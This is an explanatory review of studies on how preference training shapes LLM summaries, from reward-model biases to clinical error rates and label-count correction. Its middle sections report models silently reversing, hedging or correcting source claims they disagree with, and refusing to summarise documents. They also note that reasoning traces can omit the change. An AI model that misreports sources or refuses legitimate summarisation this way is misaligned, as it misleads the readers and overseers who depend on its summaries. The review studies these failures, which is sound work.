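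Four open-weight reward models gave the more structured version, typically a list, a higher score in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The models differed more from people on length, jargon and vagueness. They favoured the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They also favoured vague answers, which touched on many points without detail, about 61% of the time. On both jargon and vagueness, their scores went against the majority of human raters in more than half of the pairs.

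The models may have learned some of these preferences from their training data. In a sample of that data, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. A reward model could exaggerate a preference as small as the one for jargon, as one seems to have done with people's mild dislike of hedged wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by training the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Using pairs that targeted length, jargon and vagueness together lowered the preference for longer answers to 45.2% and for vague ones to 38.5%, with almost no loss on a general test of reward models.

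The result for structure is less certain than the others. The appendix prints an instruction for GPT-4o to remove flattery where the instruction to remove structure should be, probably because of a copying mistake. The experiment also used general questions, not requests for summaries. A reward for vagueness would still matter a great deal in summaries, because a model can easily make a summary vague by leaving out details.

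### Does post-training make summaries better?

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) was an early study in which people rated news summaries by ten models. It concluded that instruction tuning mattered more than model size. Instruction tuning could mean either SFT or reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The models are also now mainly of historical interest.

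*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) tested 19 small models and found, by contrast, that most performed about equally well with and without tuning, and that the untuned versions were often more factually consistent. The exception was Llama 3.2, whose untuned versions included too many details. The study also found that size isn't decisive, since the best small models matched models with 70 billion parameters.

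The preference stage is easier to isolate in an experiment by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They started from base models, applied SFT on Reddit summaries, and then trained on the human preferences collected by Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-5-nano compared the results with human-written summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. The news articles tested whether any improvement carried over to a different kind of text. These are the percentages of comparisons that Llama 3.1 8B won:

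| Training on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. All three preference methods (DPO, PPO and GRPO) raised the win rate on news by 22 to 24 points over SFT. On Reddit posts, DPO raised it by 30 points and GRPO by 3, while PPO lowered it by 15, a drop that Karouzos and colleagues partly attribute to PPO's unstable training. For OLMo 3 7B, PPO added 5 points on Reddit posts and about 3 on news, while GRPO added 8 on Reddit posts and about 4 on news.

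Preference training usually produced summaries that the judge, GPT-5-nano, rated higher, even on a new kind of text. It is unclear whether they were also more faithful, because the main results for summaries don't measure faithfulness separately. The researchers compared GPT-5-nano's ratings with those of people only on question answering. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that other chat models acting as judges favoured long and vague answers more than people did.

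The summaries also became more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each text and measured how much their meanings differed, with zero meaning identical. The score fell from 0.46 after SFT to 0.24 after DPO, as the theory of sharpening would predict. When they instead used a larger model's news summaries as the preferred examples in training, the score fell below 0.1 for DPO and similar methods. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses" and ended with what the article recommended, compared with 0.2% of human summaries. The judge still preferred these models' summaries to the human ones in about 80% of comparisons. A template with a place for a recommendation could prompt the model to supply one that isn't in the source, though a manager might welcome the fixed format.

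### Fabrication, omission and overgeneralisation

Suppose a customer writes, "Two of the three kettles I bought in March leaked, and the shop has refunded one of them." A summary could misreport this in several ways.

| Error | Faulty summary | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Two of three kettles leaked, one scalded the customer, and the shop refunded one. | The message mentions no injury. |
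| Omission | Two of the three kettles a customer bought leaked. | The refund is missing. |
| Overgeneralisation | The shop's kettles leak, and it gives refunds. | Two kettles have become all kettles, and one refund has become a policy. |

A checker can find a fabrication by looking for each claim in the source. An omission is an error only if the reader needed the missing detail, so the checker has to read the source and decide what was important. Overgeneralisation is easy to miss because the message does mention leaking kettles and a refund. Sometimes a model changes a claim because the claim conflicts with what it learned in training, which is a separate problem.

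### Broader conclusions than the source

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) ran the largest test of overgeneralisation, described in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries, written by ten chat models, of 200 abstracts from scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it made an unquantified claim about a whole category, put a finding in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, "bariatric surgery was associated with less cancer" describes one study's patients, but "is associated" applies the finding to patients in general.

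Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already had a generalised conclusion in this sense. The table gives the share of the abstracts' summaries that had one. One prompt only asked for a summary, another told the model to work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
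| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made every model tested except Claude more likely to produce generalised conclusions. Across all the models, the odds of such a conclusion were 1.90 times those with the simple prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies in the prompt made them more likely, much as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they didn't test this explanation.

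They report that the Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the original abstracts, and recommend Claude for summarising science. The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for the older versions. Its 40% is almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41%, but the difference from the originals was barely significant for ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047) and narrowly non-significant for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p = 0.064).

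The chat models' summaries of the 100 full articles were also compared with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The experts' summaries weren't significantly more general than the articles. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times those for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds ratios are larger than ratios of percentages when the outcome is common, so this doesn't mean that nearly five times as many summaries had a generalised conclusion. On the abstracts, for instance, the odds for Llama 3.3's summaries were 39 times those for the originals, but the share with generalised conclusions rose only from 20% to 89%. The experts were also writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalised more.

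Many of these changes are small, and some may be justified. Of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of the 200 abstracts, 51 changed a specific claim into an unquantified one, 41 changed the past tense to the present, and only 5 turned a finding into a recommendation. But small changes can mislead. A trial found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and omitted the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

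The study doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, since all ten models were finished chat models with no base versions for comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may favour confident, widely applicable answers, and that models learn to write them. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, then still a research preview, generalised less than most of the other new models, but this is weak support because a preview is still a post-trained chat model. Anthropic also uses human feedback, so Claude's results show that it needn't have a large effect of this kind.

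Sharpening alone probably isn't the cause either. It acts like a lower temperature, and the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. If preference training does broaden conclusions, it more likely does so by changing which wording the model is most likely to produce. The lower odds at zero also give users who can set the temperature a reason to choose zero for summaries.

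### How often models fabricate and omit

Most recent counts of fabrications and omissions come from medicine, where clinicians can check a summary against the patient's record. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check sentences in notes that models had written from consultations. The review *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* gives figures from two other studies, by Song and colleagues (2025) and Grolleau and colleagues (2026).

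| Study | Model | Amount checked | Fabrications | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 18 set-ups | 12,999 sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Song and colleagues | Based on Llama 3 8B | 50 notes | 1 | 6 |
| Grolleau and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 summaries | 2 | 25 |

Errors look rarer when counted per sentence than per summary. If 1.47% of sentences contain a fabrication and the errors are independent, about 26% of 20-sentence notes will contain at least one. The rates per summary are uncertain because the samples are small. With 2 fabrications in 100 summaries, the true fabrication rate could be as high as 7%, and with 25 omissions, the true omission rate could be anywhere from 17% to 35%.

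Asgari and colleagues first posted their results in September 2024, so the models they tested are old. Most of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which has a commercial interest in the technology. Gemini 2.5 Pro is more recent but no longer Google's newest model. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* treats Gemini's 25 omissions as a warning against assuming that newer models have solved the problem.

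Omissions outnumber fabrications in all three studies, and doctors using such tools report the same pattern. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians gave written feedback on 147 occasions. The feedback was mostly positive, but the inaccuracies they mentioned were more often missing or confusing information than fabrications. In one potentially dangerous fabrication, the summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the record said "moderate".

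Many fabrications are plausible inferences from the source. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* describes several cases in which a doctor said a drug was under consideration or ready to give, and the summary said the patient had received it. Two of the 31 summaries also put events in the wrong order. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one summary said a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient was getting worse, when the real reason was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose. A rater who only skimmed the record could easily accept mistakes like these.

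Newer models still make errors with numbers. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on summaries of clinical trials. The average score for factual accuracy was 2.29 on a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 is fully faithful, and the three models had broadly similar results. Only one annotator scored the 51 pairs of outputs, so the figure is rough.

None of these clinical figures separates the effect of preference training from that of the rest of a model's training. They also depend heavily on what each study counts as an error. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such studies, published fabrication rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The firm therefore can't apply a rate from a clinical study to customer complaints. It has to compare a sample of its own summaries with the original messages, because its managers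 see only the summaries and can't tell what is missing.

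## When a model changes what a source says without telling the reader

A model may also change a claim because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) call this "alignment-induced unfaithfulness" and test 22 models and checkpoints for it. They use "alignment" to mean training that makes models safe and socially acceptable.

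### The paired documents and the FaithGap

The dataset has 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which averages 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. One document contains a claim the model accepts, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other contains one it rejects, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth.

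Of the pairs, 386 cover safety topics (health misinformation, scientific misinformation and stereotypes) and 248 cover facts and maths. The other 306 cover contested questions in history, politics and science, on which the researchers expected models to have no firm belief.

Each model summarised each document in one sentence, and a second model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged whether the summary was faithful. The main measure is the FaithGap:

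$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}(\text{accepted claims}) - \text{FaithRate}(\text{rejected claims})$$

If a model makes careless mistakes equally often with both kinds of claim, they cancel out and the gap is zero.

Suppose a document says, "A two-year study of 300 gardens confirmed that singing to tomatoes makes them grow faster." A model that rates this claim as unlikely could respond in several ways.

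| Response | Summary | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | A study of 300 gardens confirmed that singing makes tomatoes grow faster. | Yes |
| Open disclaimer | A study of 300 gardens confirmed that singing makes tomatoes grow faster. [Note: other research contradicts this.] | Yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that singing may make tomatoes grow faster. | No |
| Inserted correction | A study confirmed that singing makes tomatoes grow faster. However, singing has no effect on plants. | No |
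| Refusal | I can't summarise this document because it contains misinformation. | No |
| Silent inversion | A study of 300 gardens found that singing does not make tomatoes grow faster. | No |

A reader of the inserted correction can't tell whether the second sentence comes from the study or the model, which is a good reason to treat the correction differently from a separate note. Silent inversion is the most misleading response because it leaves the reader believing the opposite of what the document says. Zahraei and colleagues also count a response as unfaithful if it adds words such as "debunked" or describes the document as fiction or satire.

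The documents in a pair match more closely on some topics than on others. A maths pair may differ only in the value of an integral. A stereotype pair may contrast a statement that people of all religions vary widely with an insult to one religion, so the two differ in offensiveness as well as in truth.

### Larger gaps in larger models

Every model reported accepted claims faithfully more often than rejected ones, with a difference (the FaithGap) of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The model with the smallest gap was unfaithful only to the rejected claim in 70 pairs and only to the accepted claim in 35, which is unlikely to be chance. All the models reported accepted claims faithfully at least 94% of the time, so they were able to summarise the documents.

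The average gap was 30.7 points on safety topics, 16.8 on facts and maths, and close to zero on contested questions. Models therefore seem to override a document only when they strongly favour a different answer. The gap on facts and maths also shows that this can happen when the document's claim isn't dangerous or offensive.

In all five open-weight families, the larger finished model had the larger gap. In Llama 3.1 the gap grew from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion, but in Gemma 3 it grew only from 10.7 points at 12 billion to 13.5 at 27 billion. Zahraei and colleagues call this a "reverse scaling law", which is a strong name for a pattern based on two sizes per family. They suggest that larger models hold firmer beliefs and detect conflicts more reliably.

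Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32.3 points, compared with 20.5 for GPT-4o and 15.8 for DeepSeek-V3. But most of Claude's failures were easy to see. When it disagreed with a document on a safety topic, it refused 46.6% of the time and reversed the claim without telling the reader only 1.3% of the time. GPT-4o rarely refused but reversed 14.5% of these claims, so its summaries were more likely to mislead despite its smaller gap. All three developers have since released newer models.

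### What happens at each training stage

The public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 had these FaithGaps, in percentage points:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final, after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap rose sharply with DPO in all four models, and RLVR reversed little of the rise. In Tülu 3, the larger model had a smaller gap than the smaller model after SFT and a larger gap only after DPO, so size alone doesn't produce the effect.

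On safety topics, Tülu 3 70B faithfully reported 90.9% of rejected claims after SFT but only 36.3% after DPO, while silent inversions rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Zahraei and colleagues write that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the change visible. Their figures don't support that for this model, because hedging also rose, from 2.3% to 4.9%, and silent inversions already made up 68% of the failures before DPO, compared with 74% after it.

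The researchers didn't measure the FaithGap of any base model, so the gaps after SFT may include some that existed before post-training. They did include the base version of OLMo 3 7B in a different test. They sampled summaries from the final model, then calculated how much more probable each summary *y* became when a checkpoint was also given the document *x*:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\,\big[\log P(y|x) - \log P(y)\big]$$

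where |*y*| is the length of the summary. Every checkpoint gave faithful summaries the higher score more than half the time. On safety topics, though, the base model did so more often than the final model, and the clearest drop came with DPO. This suggests that post-training weakened the preference for faithful summaries of such documents.

### Three attempts to find the cause

In the first experiment, Zahraei and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model using the Tülu 3 recipe, with and without safety data, meaning examples in which the assistant refused, gave a warning or otherwise acted to avoid harm. They replaced the removed examples with repeats of others to keep the amount of training the same.

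| FaithGap, in points | SFT, all data | SFT, no safety data | DPO, all data | DPO, no safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety topics | 17.1 | 14.9 | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Facts and maths | 10.0 | 10.3 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| All topics | 9.7 | 8.7 | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Safety data therefore contributed to the gap on safety topics. The researchers call it a primary driver, but more than four fifths of that gap remained after DPO without safety data, even though the model's score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4. The filter kept examples in which the assistant only corrected a fact, which may have taught the model to correct documents too. SFT also produced nearly half of the total gap in this run, a much larger share than in the released Tülu 3 models.

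In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether the preferences were the cause. For each document about a rejected claim, they wrote a faithful and an unfaithful response in two formats, then scored the 1,880 pairs with the Tülu 3 reward model. The faithful response scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions, 78.6% on safety topics, and 50.0% on health and safety misinformation alone. For false everyday facts it scored higher in only 23.1% of pairs, so the reward model usually gave the higher score to the response that didn't report the false fact.

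In Zahraei and colleagues' study, the reward model preferred faithful responses about as often on facts and maths (78.0%) as on safety topics (78.6%), but the gap in Tülu 3 8B after DPO was 21.0 points on facts and maths and 52.4 on safety topics. Their conclusion that the signal in favour of faithfulness is weakest where the gap is largest therefore doesn't hold for these two main groups. When they scored real model outputs instead of their own templates, the reward model slightly favoured the unfaithful ones on safety topics, though not significantly. They suspect that the unfaithful outputs scored well because they were fluent and well organised.

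In the third experiment, the researchers changed the preferences. They repeated the DPO stage on the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of a rejected claim and the rejected response was an unfaithful one. The new model's FaithGap was 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 of the released DPO model on the same prompt.

However, the new pairs achieved little compared with the SFT checkpoint, which already had a gap of only 6.3 points on this prompt. On safety topics, the share of rejected claims reported faithfully was 86.0% after SFT, 55.2% after the standard DPO and 85.0% after DPO with the new pairs. The experiment shows that DPO needn't produce a large gap, but the benefit may have come from leaving out the standard preference data rather than from adding faithful summaries. The researchers also didn't test whether the new model was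 still as safe or as capable as the released one.

Zahraei and colleagues warn that their results don't separate the effect of the DPO algorithm from the effect of the preferences used in training. RLHF with the same preferences might produce the same gap. To find out, someone would have to train matched models with different algorithms on identical data.

### Labels, extracts and real posts

The same problem affects classification. In one test, models had to say whether a document supported a claim, contradicted it or did neither. The documents always supported the claim, and the researchers counted "neither" as hedging. Across 19 open-weight checkpoints, the FaithGap averaged 33.0 points on safety topics, 13.2 on facts and maths, and 0.8 on contested questions.

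In Tülu 3, DPO added most of the gap in summaries but little of the gap in these labels. The label gap rose only from 28.2 points after SFT to 31.4 after DPO in the 8B model, and from 34.1 to 37.5 in the 70B model. In OLMo 3 32B, DPO added most of the label gap, raising it from 3.7 points to 22.8.

Asking the models to copy the document's conclusion word for word worked better for most of them. No open-weight model had a gap above 12.1 points, but Claude's was 45.4. A firm can't assume that extraction is safe just because it leaves little room for rewording.

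The researchers also tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. The models' summaries were unfaithful in 37.2% to 45.7% of cases. Including a second set written after step-by-step reasoning, only 2 of the 4,592 responses were silent inversions. Hedging was the most common failure overall. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that claims in informal posts are less forceful than those in the artificial documents, so models soften the claims instead of reversing them.

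They describe these rates as a lower bound on alignment-induced unfaithfulness. This is hard to justify because the posts were not compared with similar posts that make accepted claims, so some of the hedging might have appeared whatever the posts said. The judge was also instructed to count phrases such as "claims" and "according to the document" as hedging if the source stated its claim as fact. But in a summary of an anonymous post, "the author claims" may be ordinary attribution.

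### Why reasoning and instructions help some models and harm others

Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the summary widened the FaithGap in Llama 3.1 70B from 26.1 to 40.7 points, but narrowed it in the DPO version of Tülu 3 70B from 31.2 to 26.1. On safety topics, reasoning roughly halved silent inversions in both models, from 27.5% to 14.0% in Llama and from 46.9% to 22.3% in Tülu. Tülu replaced many of these inversions with faithful summaries, but Llama became much less faithful overall because hedges, corrections, refusals and other visible changes rose from about 17% of its summaries to 60%. The FaithGap counts a hedge and an inversion equally, so it can rise even when the most misleading errors become rarer.

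A model can use its reasoning to work out what a document claims or to judge whether the claim is true. When Claude reasoned about documents containing rejected claims, it argued in 65.1% of cases that the source was misinformation or otherwise untrustworthy. DeepSeek-V3 discussed the document neutrally in 81.3% of cases. With reasoning, Claude reported only 10.3% of rejected claims faithfully. It also treated accepted claims as suspect, reporting 42.4% of them faithfully, down from 99.0%. Both rates fell by similar amounts, so its FaithGap hardly changed.

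Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reliably catch these errors. In 13.4% of GPT-4o's cases, the reasoning never mentioned that the summary would change the claim.

On the real posts, reasoning made all seven models more faithful, by 1.2 to 26.2 points. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) also found in *Task Matters* that asking for an explanation made models rely more on a supplied passage. Reasoning may therefore harm Claude and Llama 3.1 70B only on documents that look like deliberate misinformation.

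Zahraei and colleagues also told 15 models to report only what the document stated, without adding any knowledge, opinion or judgement. Faithfulness to rejected claims rose from 78.6% to 96.1% in GPT-4o, from 69.6% to 86.8% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 66.7% to 75.5% in Claude. It fell in four models, including Gemma 3 12B (from 86.7% to 80.1%) and Tülu 3 8B (from 73.2% to 68.0%).

Gemma had often reported a stereotype and added a separate note of disagreement, which counts as faithful. When the instruction ruled out such notes, Gemma often changed the claim or refused, and its faithfulness on stereotypes fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. The loss of these notes can't explain why Tülu 3 8B's faithfulness also fell, because that model hadn't been writing them. A firm should therefore test such an instruction on its own model before relying on it.

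People with access to a model's weights can also try shifting its internal activations. In Gemma 3 27B, the researchers found a direction in the activations that distinguished between reporting a claim and distancing the summary from it. Shifting the activations along that direction raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 documents.

### Artificial documents and an automatic judge

Few real documents present an insult as the finding of a large international study, so a model might reasonably suspect a trick. Zahraei and colleagues chose this style so that a model couldn't reject the claim on the grounds that the document looked unreliable. They accept that the gap they measured with these documents isn't an estimate of its size in ordinary use.

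The way a false claim is presented can matter a great deal. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave models of 3 to 4 billion parameters false facts, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. They then measured how often the models completed a statement with the false fact and not the one they had learned:

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, chat | Full passage, base | Full passage, chat |
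|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Post-training made all three models much less willing to accept a false statement on its own, but made little difference when a convincing passage supported the statement. The large gaps in Zahraei and colleagues' study came from convincing passages of this kind. Both results can be right, because Pandere and colleagues used small models and harmless facts, and the FaithGap was smallest in small models and on topics unrelated to safety. They also didn't instruct their models to report what the text said, so sticking to a known fact wasn't necessarily a mistake.

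The closest independent support comes from *The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models on 2,032 pairs of questions about short texts. In each pair, the text explicitly supported a stereotypical answer to one of the questions. The models got that question wrong and the other right in 4.7% to 18.9% of pairs, while the human participants never did. Comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models suggest that the problem appears after instruction training, but they don't isolate the effect of preference training.

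Models also override source texts on subjects unrelated to safety. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from a passage. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its beliefs than when the passage agreed with them. Contradictions had little effect when the study's six models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. Summaries can also lose a source's tone rather than its facts. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports that they lose some of the source's emotional language after RLHF, and that the loss persists with DPO.

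Using a model as the judge is a more serious concern, because what it learned in training can influence its judgements. Sun and colleagues stopped grading free-text answers automatically for most of their tasks after finding that the grading was inaccurate when a text conflicted with the judge's knowledge. Zahraei and colleagues had five people label 100 outputs, and the majority agreed with the judge on whether each one was faithful. That makes frequent errors unlikely, but 100 outputs are too few to rule out an error rate of 2% or 3%, and all of them came from one model. The five people also used the same definitions as the judge, so their agreement doesn't settle whether "claims" should count as unfaithful.

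### Should a model correct a dangerous claim?

One of the test documents recommends that infants sleep on their stomachs, which raises the risk of sudden death. A parent who read a faithful summary might follow that advice. On this view, a model that changes the claim is doing what its developers intended, and the FaithGap counts a safety measure as a fault.

Zahraei and colleagues reply that the right response depends on the request. A model should give safe advice when someone asks how to put a baby to sleep, but when someone asks what a document claims, it should report the claim and can add that the claim is wrong. Their measure still counts an answer as faithful if it adds a separate disclaimer, so it doesn't require models to pass on dangerous claims without comment.

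A disclaimer gives the parent the same warning as a silent correction, and it also tells a doctor or a moderator that the document contains dangerous advice. If the model silently reverses the advice instead, someone searching the summaries for dangerous advice would miss that document.

The reply is less helpful when the output has no room for a disclaimer. A pipeline that accepts only "supports" or "contradicts" can't record both that a document supports a claim and that the claim is false. The firm could add a second field for the model's objections. Zahraei and colleagues didn't test this, but Gemma's results suggest that it would work better than forbidding the model to object.

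## What these errors do to a pipeline's results, and how to correct them

The firm rarely looks at individual labels. It uses them in a database and a monthly count, and errors that look small in a test can distort both. If 8,000 of the 10,000 labels pass the 0.90 threshold with a mean confidence of 95%, but only 85% of them are right, the firm has 1,200 wrong labels where it expected 400. Recalibration would bring the scores closer to the labels' actual accuracy, but the firm would still have to decide which labels to accept, and it can do that directly from cases whose correct labels are known.

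### Setting the threshold from labelled cases

Staff pick 500 messages at random and label them without seeing the model's labels. For each possible threshold, the firm counts how many of the 500 labels would pass and how many of those are wrong:

| Threshold | Labels that pass | Wrong | Error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 400 | 60 | 15% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 21 | 7% | 10% |
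| 0.98 | 200 | 6 | 3% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 4% |

The last column is a one-sided 95% bound, roughly the highest true error rate that fits the sample. If the firm wants at most 5% errors among the labels it accepts, the observed error rate is low enough at 0.98, but the bound is below 5% only at 0.99. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) calls this error rate "risk" and the share of cases the model handles alone "coverage". Using 0.99 here reduces coverage from 80% to 30%. If staff labelled another 500 messages and the error rate at 0.98 stayed at 3%, the bound there would drop just below 5% and the model could handle 4,000 messages instead of 3,000.

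Testing several thresholds on a sample makes it more likely that one will look accurate enough by luck. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, avoid this problem by limiting errors as a share of the whole dataset, counting the experts' labels as correct. Lowering the threshold can never reduce that share, and they prove that a separate bound at each threshold is therefore enough. Experts label every item with confidence below the chosen threshold, and the finished dataset meets the error target with 95% probability, no matter how poorly calibrated the model's confidence is.

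The test used GPT-4o's stated confidence and a target of 5% errors. Each cell gives the share of labels left to GPT-4o, then the error in the whole dataset.

| Task | Fixed threshold of 0.90 | Fixed threshold of 0.95 | Threshold from labelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on global warming | 62.5%, 10.1% | 25.1%, 0.8% | 28.1%, 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 50.4%, 7.1% | 2.7%, 0.1% | 18.1%, 3.8% |
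| Political bias of articles | 17.8%, 3.0% | 8.4%, 1.1% | 13.8%, 4.1% |

The error in the last column is the level that 95% of 1,000 trials stayed below. A fixed threshold of 0.90 was too lax on two tasks and fine on the third, and it took labelled cases to tell which. The savings were modest, though, and a 5% error target for the whole dataset allows a higher error rate among the model's labels. On global warming, about 15% of the labels left to GPT-4o could be wrong. A firm that acts on each label should limit the error rate among the model labels it accepts, as in the first table.

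No threshold works if the scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared several kinds of confidence score for a small model, Gemma 2 2B, mostly on reading comprehension. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07, but it took 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers and ranked them little better than chance. The best score came from a linear classifier trained on the model's internal features to predict whether an answer was right. It had an AUROC of about 0.88, despite an ECE of 0.22.

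Users of commercial models can't read those features, so Alves and Vermeersch also trained classifiers on the text of the passage, question and answer alone. These reached an AUROC of 0.80. The firm could do the same with its labelled messages, but it would probably have to retrain for new kinds of text. On the 164 questions from TruthfulQA, even the classifier with access to the internal features reached only 0.62, about the same as asking the model to grade its own answer.

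### Correcting a count

A threshold controls individual labels. A count needs a different repair, because a classifier can be accurate and still give a badly wrong total.

Suppose 10% of the 10,000 messages are complaints. The model's sensitivity (the share of complaints it labels as complaints) and specificity (the share of other messages it labels "other") are both 90%. It correctly labels 900 of the 1,000 complaints but mislabels 900 of the 9,000 other messages as complaints. It therefore counts 1,800 complaints, or 18% of all messages, even though it is 90% accurate. The same error rate produces nine times as many mistakes among the other messages because there are nine times as many of them.

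In symbols, with θ for the true share, *p* for the share the model flags, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity,

$$p = \text{Se}\,\theta + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\theta)$$

Collecting the terms in θ gives *p* = (Se + Sp − 1)θ + (1 − Sp), and therefore

$$\theta = \frac{p+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$$

For the firm, this gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%. Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct results from imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for language models that grade other models' answers.

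Correcting for a model's errors can change an estimate substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 British police logs. After people reviewed 250 segments of the logs and the researchers adjusted for the errors this revealed, the estimate fell to 5.0%. The estimate for strong evidence of mental ill health rose after correction.

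The formula divides any mistake in the error rates by Se + Sp − 1, known as Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking J before trusting a corrected figure. The firm's model has a J of 0.8. If staff put its specificity at 91% instead of 90%, the estimate moves from 10% to 11.1%. For a model with sensitivity and specificity of 60%, J is 0.2 and the same one-point error moves the estimate to 14.3%. At a J of zero, the model flags complaints and other messages equally often, so its count contains no information about the true share.

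Correction is harder still for rare categories. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of what it flags is harmless. The paper's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. Measuring such a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of labelling, because a model with a rate of 1% could still make no errors on 300 harmless items. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looked for pregnancy in police crash reports, dealt with this by correcting the count only within a preselected group of reports where pregnancy was far more common.

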